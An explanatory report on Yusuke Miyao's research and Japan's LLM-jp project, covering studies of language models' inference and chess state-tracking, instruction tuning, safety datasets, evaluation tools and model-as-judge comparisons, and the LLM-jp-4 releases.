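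Miyao listed inaccuracy, cost, bias, opacity and sensitivity to prompt wording as known faults, and predicted that researchers would gradually fix them, though he gave no timetable. He also said that legal and ethical problems needed handling, but did not cover them in the talk.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Miyao's claim about truth concerns a guarantee, so a model can become far more accurate without refuting it. In two later papers, researchers in his laboratory gave models all the information they needed and tested whether they kept to it, which is a more basic ability than recalling facts.

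The first uses the imperfective paradox, a puzzle about English verbs. If a boy was running, then he ran, but a carpenter who was building a gazebo may never have built one. This is because any stretch of running counts as running, whereas building a gazebo has an end point that the carpenter may not reach.

In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) took 100 verbs of each kind and wrote two premises for each verb, one with an interruption and one without, for a total of 400 problems. They gave these to seven freely downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to reason as a strict logician, make no common-sense assumptions and answer true, false or unknown.

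| Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athletes were running on the track. | They ran on the track. | True | 97–100% |
| The same, but it started to hail. | They ran on the track. | True | 85–98% |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | He built a gazebo. | Unknown | 0–47% |
| The same, but a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on. | He built a gazebo. | False | 3–47% |

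On the uninterrupted gazebo type, six of the seven models scored 6% or less. They seem to have assumed for every verb that if people were doing something, they did it. Even after an interruption such as the storm, the models accepted the conclusion in 46% to 75% of cases. But the accuracy figures in the last row are a little strict. Nearly half of two models' answers were neither "true" nor "false", and "unknown" is defensible in these cases because the carpenter could have started again after the storm.

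Miyao's 2014 inference program had too little knowledge about the world, whereas these models supply the usual ending even when the text doesn't include it.

Changing the prompts mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, because the models began to reject the inference for almost every verb. When Ma and Miyao told the models to first imagine three ways the event might stop short, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 2% to 97% on the uninterrupted gazebo type but fell from 98% to 0% on the uninterrupted running type. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 rose from 6% to 98% on the gazebo type and fell from 100% to 15% on the running type.

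Larger models did better. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the version with 1.5 billion parameters accepted every unfinished project as complete. The version with 32 billion judged 91% of them correctly and still accepted most of the valid inferences about activities such as running. This fits Miyao's prediction of gradual improvement, as does the language model that passed the multiple-choice section of the bar exam in Shin's 2026 study. Because size made such a difference, the scores of the seven small models are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which Ma and Miyao did not test.

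Ma and Miyao suggest that the models encode the difference between *was building* and *built* but that a bias toward predicting success overrides it. Their evidence is weak because they measured how similarly an older model, BERT, represents the two forms, not how the seven tested models do, and the correlation is based on only four classes of verb.

The other paper uses chess, where the moves played so far determine the position. In *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues took 10,000 real games, cut each one off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write out the resulting position in a standard notation.

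Harang and colleagues compared the model's board with the true one by the moves each allows. Counting wrong squares would be a poor measure, because a board with a missing king matches the true one on 63 of 64 squares but is useless for playing chess. Their program makes four random legal moves from the model's board and checks whether the same sequence is legal on the true board. The score is the share of sequences that pass. If nine in ten moves are also legal on the true board at each step, the score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

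Looking further ahead makes the test stricter but harder to run, because almost every long sequence fails and finding one that passes takes exponentially more samples. Harang and colleagues avoided this by estimating the pass rate at each step separately and multiplying the results. If the pass rate is the same at every step, the number of samples then grows only with the square of the length.

GPT-4o's average score was about 0.6 after 5 moves and 0.015 after 50. Random boards scored about 0.0008 after 5 moves, so the model clearly knew something about the position, but it lost track as the games went on. According to *ChessQA* (2025), a separate test by Cooper also found failures to reconstruct the board over long games.

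GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Harang and colleagues warn that different prompts could change the results considerably. When the model answered wrongly, it may also have tracked the position correctly but written it down incorrectly. An ordinary chess program updates the board from the same moves without error, so Miyao's 2023 advice to connect the language model to a specialised system is easy to follow for a task like this. The advice is harder to apply to the carpenter's gazebo, because a program would first have to work out what the sentence implies.

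## Tuning and evaluating LLM-jp's models, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the month of Miyao's talk, about 30 NLP researchers formed a study group called LLM-jp to build their own Japanese language models. The project's report, *LLM-jp* (2024), gives their reasons. A few large organisations controlled most of the computing power and no longer published how they built their best models. Japanese made up 0.11% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, and the group blamed this small share for GPT-3's weaker Japanese. They also worried that models trained mainly on English would overshadow Japanese culture, and that relying on foreign models would drain intellectual assets from the country. They decided to publish everything, including their discussions and failures, and to allow commercial use.

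None of the people who trained LLM-jp's first model, a 13-billion-parameter model released in October 2023, had solid experience with models of more than 10 billion parameters. In April 2024, NII set up the Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC) to host the work. Sadao Kurohashi, NII's director-general, also directs the centre. LLM-jp had over 1,500 participants by June 2024 and over 2,700 by April 2026, according to LLMC's *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* (2026).

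Miyao works on evaluation and on tuning, the further training that makes a pretrained model answer requests as users want. Other groups collect the text and train the base models. In 2025 he ran the tuning and evaluation group with Yugo Murawaki of Kyoto University and Saku Sugawara of NII. The programme for LLMC's symposium of 5 November 2026, *第2回オープン大規模言語モデルシンポジウム*, lists nine working groups, with Miyao speaking for his group and Satoshi Sekine for the safety group.

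### Alignment and the fruit question

Miyao explained the purpose of tuning in a talk in September 2024. A language model continues a text with plausible words, but a plausible continuation is not necessarily an answer. His example was the request "Tell me your favourite fruit", given to LLM-jp's second 13-billion-parameter model. One output was a remark that fruit varies with the season, followed by an invitation for readers to name their own favourites between 13 and 20 July, multiple answers allowed. This is a reasonable continuation, since the same words could introduce a survey on a web page. Another output addressed the request, but with the odd explanation that the model had no favourite because it was supposed to be "an AI with emotions".

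Miyao uses "alignment" to mean controlling a model so that its responses match what users want and expect. He treats safety as part of this, so the model should also avoid biased or harmful output and respect human ethics. Other researchers also use the word for the question of whether a capable AI system would pursue goals that its makers did not intend. Neither this talk nor Miyao's *Assessing the Japanese Language Understanding Capabilities of LLMs* (November 2025) addresses catastrophic risk or regulation.

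LLM-jp began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict good answers to sample requests. In February 2024 it added direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Much of the early data was machine-translated English, but the project also used requests and answers that people wrote from scratch in Japanese.

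For safety, LLM-jp trained its April 2024 model on 945 examples from AnswerCarefully, a collection of risky questions with suitable replies. Sekine and others built the collection, which later grew to about 1,800 examples on subjects such as hate, information leaks and misinformation. In 2026, *AnswerCarefullyデータセットの拡張*, by Suzuki, Takahashi and Su Myat Noe, described two additions: questions on which regions or cultures disagree, and questions that need care only because of the accompanying image.

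Satoru Katsumata, Takashi Kodama and Miyao looked for ways to make models safer while losing as little usefulness as possible, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. *評価・チューニングWG 研究成果報告* (Miyao, Murawaki and Sugawara, 2025) summarises the results for models with 13 billion and 172 billion parameters. Preference optimisation on safety examples alone made the models much less useful. Mixing in examples of useful answers reduced that loss and also gave the best safety results.

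### Scoring without a judge: llm-jp-eval

The group released its first evaluation tool, llm-jp-eval, in October 2023. Miyao co-wrote the paper about it, Han, Ueda and colleagues (2024), *llm-jp-eval*. The tool turns each item in existing NLP test sets, at first twelve Japanese ones, into a prompt. Five of the twelve test textual entailment, which was Miyao's subject a decade earlier. In one item, Zoe has been publishing in a magazine since August and it is now October. The model must decide whether it follows that she was publishing there in September, and reply with only one of three labels. The program compares the reply with the stored answer. It requires an exact match for entailment but gives partial credit for shared characters in question answering.

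Many developers instead use a strong model such as GPT-4 to grade the answers. Han and colleagues objected that the results then depend on that model, whose grades may be biased by the order of the answers, their length, or their similarity to its own. Comparing text avoids these biases but works only for questions with known answers, which are usually short.

It also has biases, as two early results in *LLM-jp* show. The project tuned its first models on the training portions of data sets that llm-jp-eval also used. These models scored best because the tuning had worked as practice for the test, although the test questions were not in the training data. The project therefore left that data out for the second generation. The tuned versions of the second model scored lower than the untuned one, because they had learned to give long answers and many of the tests required short ones.

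By September 2024 tuning did raise the scores, as Miyao's slides show:

| Model | llm-jp-eval, before tuning | llm-jp-eval, after tuning | MT-Bench, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.3767 | 0.4596 | 4.931 |
| LLM-jp-3, 3.8 billion | 0.4231 | 0.5188 | 5.500 |
| LLM-jp-3, 13 billion | 0.5802 | 0.6168 | 6.469 |

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and another model grades the answers out of ten. The model with 13 billion parameters gained the least from tuning, but even before tuning it scored higher than the tuned model with 3.8 billion.

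Yuto Nishida, Miyao and others also used the tool to track how models learned, running it at intervals during pretraining. In sufficiently large models, translation and reading comprehension improved steadily. Entailment scores rose quickly, stalled and then rose again, while mathematics scores stayed near zero until late in training. Since December 2024 anyone has been able to submit a model to a public leaderboard that uses llm-jp-eval, and the leaderboard covered 862 models by November 2025.

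Miyao also returned to university entrance exams, working with Kyosuke Takami and Sekine. On the 2009 chemistry paper, LLM-jp's 13-billion-parameter model scored 18%, Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 scored 39%, and students averaged 70%. The models received only the text, and nearly half the questions needed a picture. But LLM-jp's model scored only 19% on the questions that could be answered from text alone.

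### Human and model judges

The quality of a short story can't be judged by checking it against a stored answer. In *日本語を対象としたLLMの大規模人手評価* (2025), Naoya Inoue and five colleagues, including Miyao, had 53 people grade ten models' responses to 484 Japanese prompts, on topics from wedding planning to quantum physics. Two or three graders marked each response from 1 to 5 for relevance, fluency, factual accuracy, detail and overall quality.

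Graders had to check facts with a search engine or in books and mark each criterion separately, so a long answer full of errors could get a low mark for accuracy and a high one for detail. They gave no accuracy mark for prompts with no factual answer, such as what policies the shogun Tokugawa Ieyasu would adopt as prime minister today.

Inoue and colleagues measured disagreement by treating marks of 1 and 2 as one verdict and marks of 4 and 5 as another. Graders agreed on most responses but gave opposite verdicts relatively often on accuracy, fluency and overall quality. Experienced annotators therefore re-marked 637 responses whose accuracy was disputed. The overall mark correlated most strongly with accuracy (0.85), compared with 0.69 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on all five criteria. CALM3, a fairly small Japanese model, also did well but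 trailed Claude and GPT-4 on relevance and accuracy.

Grading on this scale is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so the group also built a tool that uses a model as judge, despite the earlier objections. *llm-jp-judge* (Nakayama, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), which Miyao co-authored, used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its marks with human ones. The correlations between the models' average marks from GPT-4o and from humans were 0.92 for accuracy, 0.98 for relevance and 0.94 overall, but only 0.48 for fluency. GPT-4o was too generous on both fluency and accuracy, and Nakayama and colleagues considered the inflated accuracy marks a real problem. The correlations compare averages for just ten models. They are good evidence that the judge can rank models, but provide little evidence of whether it marks any particular answer correctly.

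On the tool's safety scale, a score of 1 or 2 means that a response is harmful. A harmless but unhelpful response gets 3, so a model cannot get a high score by refusing everything. Responses that score 4 or 5 count as acceptable. Across twelve models, the judge's results correlated with those of human graders at 0.90 to 0.98. The judge estimated the share of harmful responses well but again rated too many as acceptable.

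| Model | Harmful responses | Acceptable responses | Japanese MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3, 172 billion parameters | 3.6% | 92.9% | 6.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 92.6% | 8.61 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 74.4% | 8.35 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 11.3% | 85.1% | 7.56 |

LLM-jp's largest model scored about as well as Claude on safety but was much less capable. The comparison probably overstates the model's safety, because the questions came from AnswerCarefully, which LLM-jp also used for tuning. The practice data had similarly inflated the early llm-jp-eval scores.

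The judge did less well on jculture, the group's test of knowledge about Japanese culture. One question asks for the size of a *shinsho*, a small Japanese paperback format. Given a reference answer, the judge grades each response for correctness and usefulness. In informal results that Miyao showed in November 2025, people gave GPT-4 2.65, almost level with an LLM-jp model at 2.69. The judge gave GPT-4 2.29, about the same as the 2.27 it gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Its scores for the LLM-jp model and Qwen2.5 were close to the human ones.

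Momoka Furuhashi and colleagues in the group, though not Miyao, tested whether a checklist of specific points makes judges more reliable. They tried six ways of writing checklists and found none that was consistently better. Many items that failed to improve agreement with human graders resembled items that people had written. The researchers concluded that human graders need clearer criteria.

### A thousand tuned models

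Miyao's most extensive study of tuning is *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025), for which he and Yu Takagi were corresponding authors. Developers had long argued about which data to use for tuning and how much, but the published models they compared differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Harada and colleagues therefore did all the tuning themselves under the same conditions.

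The researchers took twelve untuned models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, four each from English, Chinese and Japanese projects, including one from LLM-jp. They tuned each model separately on ten English data sets, covering general requests, programming, mathematics and traditional NLP tasks, and also on all ten together. They normally used 1,000 examples per data set, but also tried 20,000 for three of the models. They repeated the main runs with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Of 1,070 runs, 1,059 succeeded. They tested the results on twelve benchmarks and reported mainly on ten of the base models, because the other two had not been tested under consistent conditions.

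Two collections of general requests, Alpaca and UltraChat, helped on most benchmarks. Mathematical data helped with mathematics, and one of the programming sets helped with much more than programming. Training on the traditional NLP tasks made the models worse at almost everything else. LIMA, a small collection carefully selected to show that quality matters more than quantity, brought no large gains. The broad pattern was similar for all the base models, but two data sets with similar effects on one model could have different effects on another, so a recipe that works for one model may fail on another.

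The best predictor of success was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a language model gives to each next word. If a model gives every word of a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives each word 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Training data with lower perplexity for the untuned model generally led to larger gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark had only a weak correlation with gains (0.112), which was not statistically significant.

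This suggests that tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Two other results support this. Tuning on 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over tuning on 1,000, and models tuned only on English that improved on an English exam benchmark tended to improve on its Japanese and Chinese counterparts too. However, Harada and colleagues did not vary perplexity while holding everything else about the data fixed, so low perplexity may just be correlated with some other quality that makes data good for tuning.

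Harada and colleagues also compared the weights before and after tuning. The weights changed most near the output, but changes about 60% of the way through the network correlated most strongly with better scores. They suggest tuning only these middle layers, which might save computing, but they did not test this. LoRA performed nearly as well as full tuning overall, with slightly better results on open-ended questions and worse results on mathematics.

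The study does not establish whether larger models behave in the same way. Its benchmarks also cover only part of what Miyao means by alignment. They test knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, and one tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but none measures how often a model gives harmful answers.

In the paper, Miyao and his co-authors promised to release all the tuned models. The ethics section is the closest he comes in these works to giving a view on the risks of open release. They did not expect major risks but acknowledged that people could use the models to generate harmful or misleading content. They planned to add a responsible-use clause and describe each model's limitations, and they encouraged only academic use, which is more cautious than LLM-jp's general policy of allowing commercial use. In November 2025, Miyao said the release was still to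 come.

### Two tuning competitions

LLM-jp also invited outsiders to improve its models through competitions. The first ran from December 2024 to March 2025, with tracks for mathematics and safety. The second, from October 2025 to March 2026, kept mathematics and replaced safety with a freestyle track. The organisers supplied evaluation tools and computing time.

According to NII's report on the second competition, *大規模言語モデル等の透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, the three best teams in mathematics answered 92.3%, 84.7% and 82.9% of secondary school problems correctly. The winners combined careful data selection with distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The freestyle winners built a speech synthesis model. All these teams used the free computing time, which in mathematics was available only to entrants in the open class. The top mathematics teams published their data and methods.

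NII concluded that providing computing time had worked. That is plausible, but the teams that asked for it may also have been the most ambitious, and NII was reporting on its own use of a grant of computing time.

### LLM-jp-4 and 4.1

The models improved quickly after 2024. NII LLMC's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4* reports that the series' smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 6.30 on the Japanese MT-Bench. Its predecessor had scored 4.64, and the previous 13-billion-parameter model 6.21. The improvement came from both better tuning and continued pretraining.

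LLM-jp-4 followed on 3 April 2026. The project trained it from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. To tune it, the project generated 5.4 billion tokens of sample answers from about 1.3 million requests, then used about 150,000 preference examples. According to NII's report on its use of the ABCI supercomputer in fiscal 2025, the two sizes of LLM-jp-4 scored 7.54 and 7.82 on the Japanese MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-4o at 7.29 and Qwen3-8B at 7.14.

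GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, and its score shows how unstable such figures are. Nakayama and colleagues had reported 8.35 for it on the same benchmark a year earlier, so the two evaluations must have differed in the judge, the version of GPT-4o or some other setting. On llm-jp-eval, which doesn't use a judge, LLM-jp-4 scored only about the same as Qwen3-8B.

The project released LLM-jp-4.1 on 28 September 2026, in three sizes from 8.6 billion to 33.2 billion parameters. This version changed only the tuning, according to NII LLMC's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026). More training data on science and mathematics improved results in those subjects and in following instructions. The models also learned to call outside programs, as Miyao had recommended in 2023. LLM-jp-4 tended to add things nobody had asked for, so the new data favoured concise answers, except for mathematics and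 science problems that need a full explanation.

LLM-jp published the sample answers and the preference data under a licence that allows commercial use. For LLM-jp-4.2, it plans to use reinforcement learning and still more data to strengthen reasoning and the ability to work as an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.
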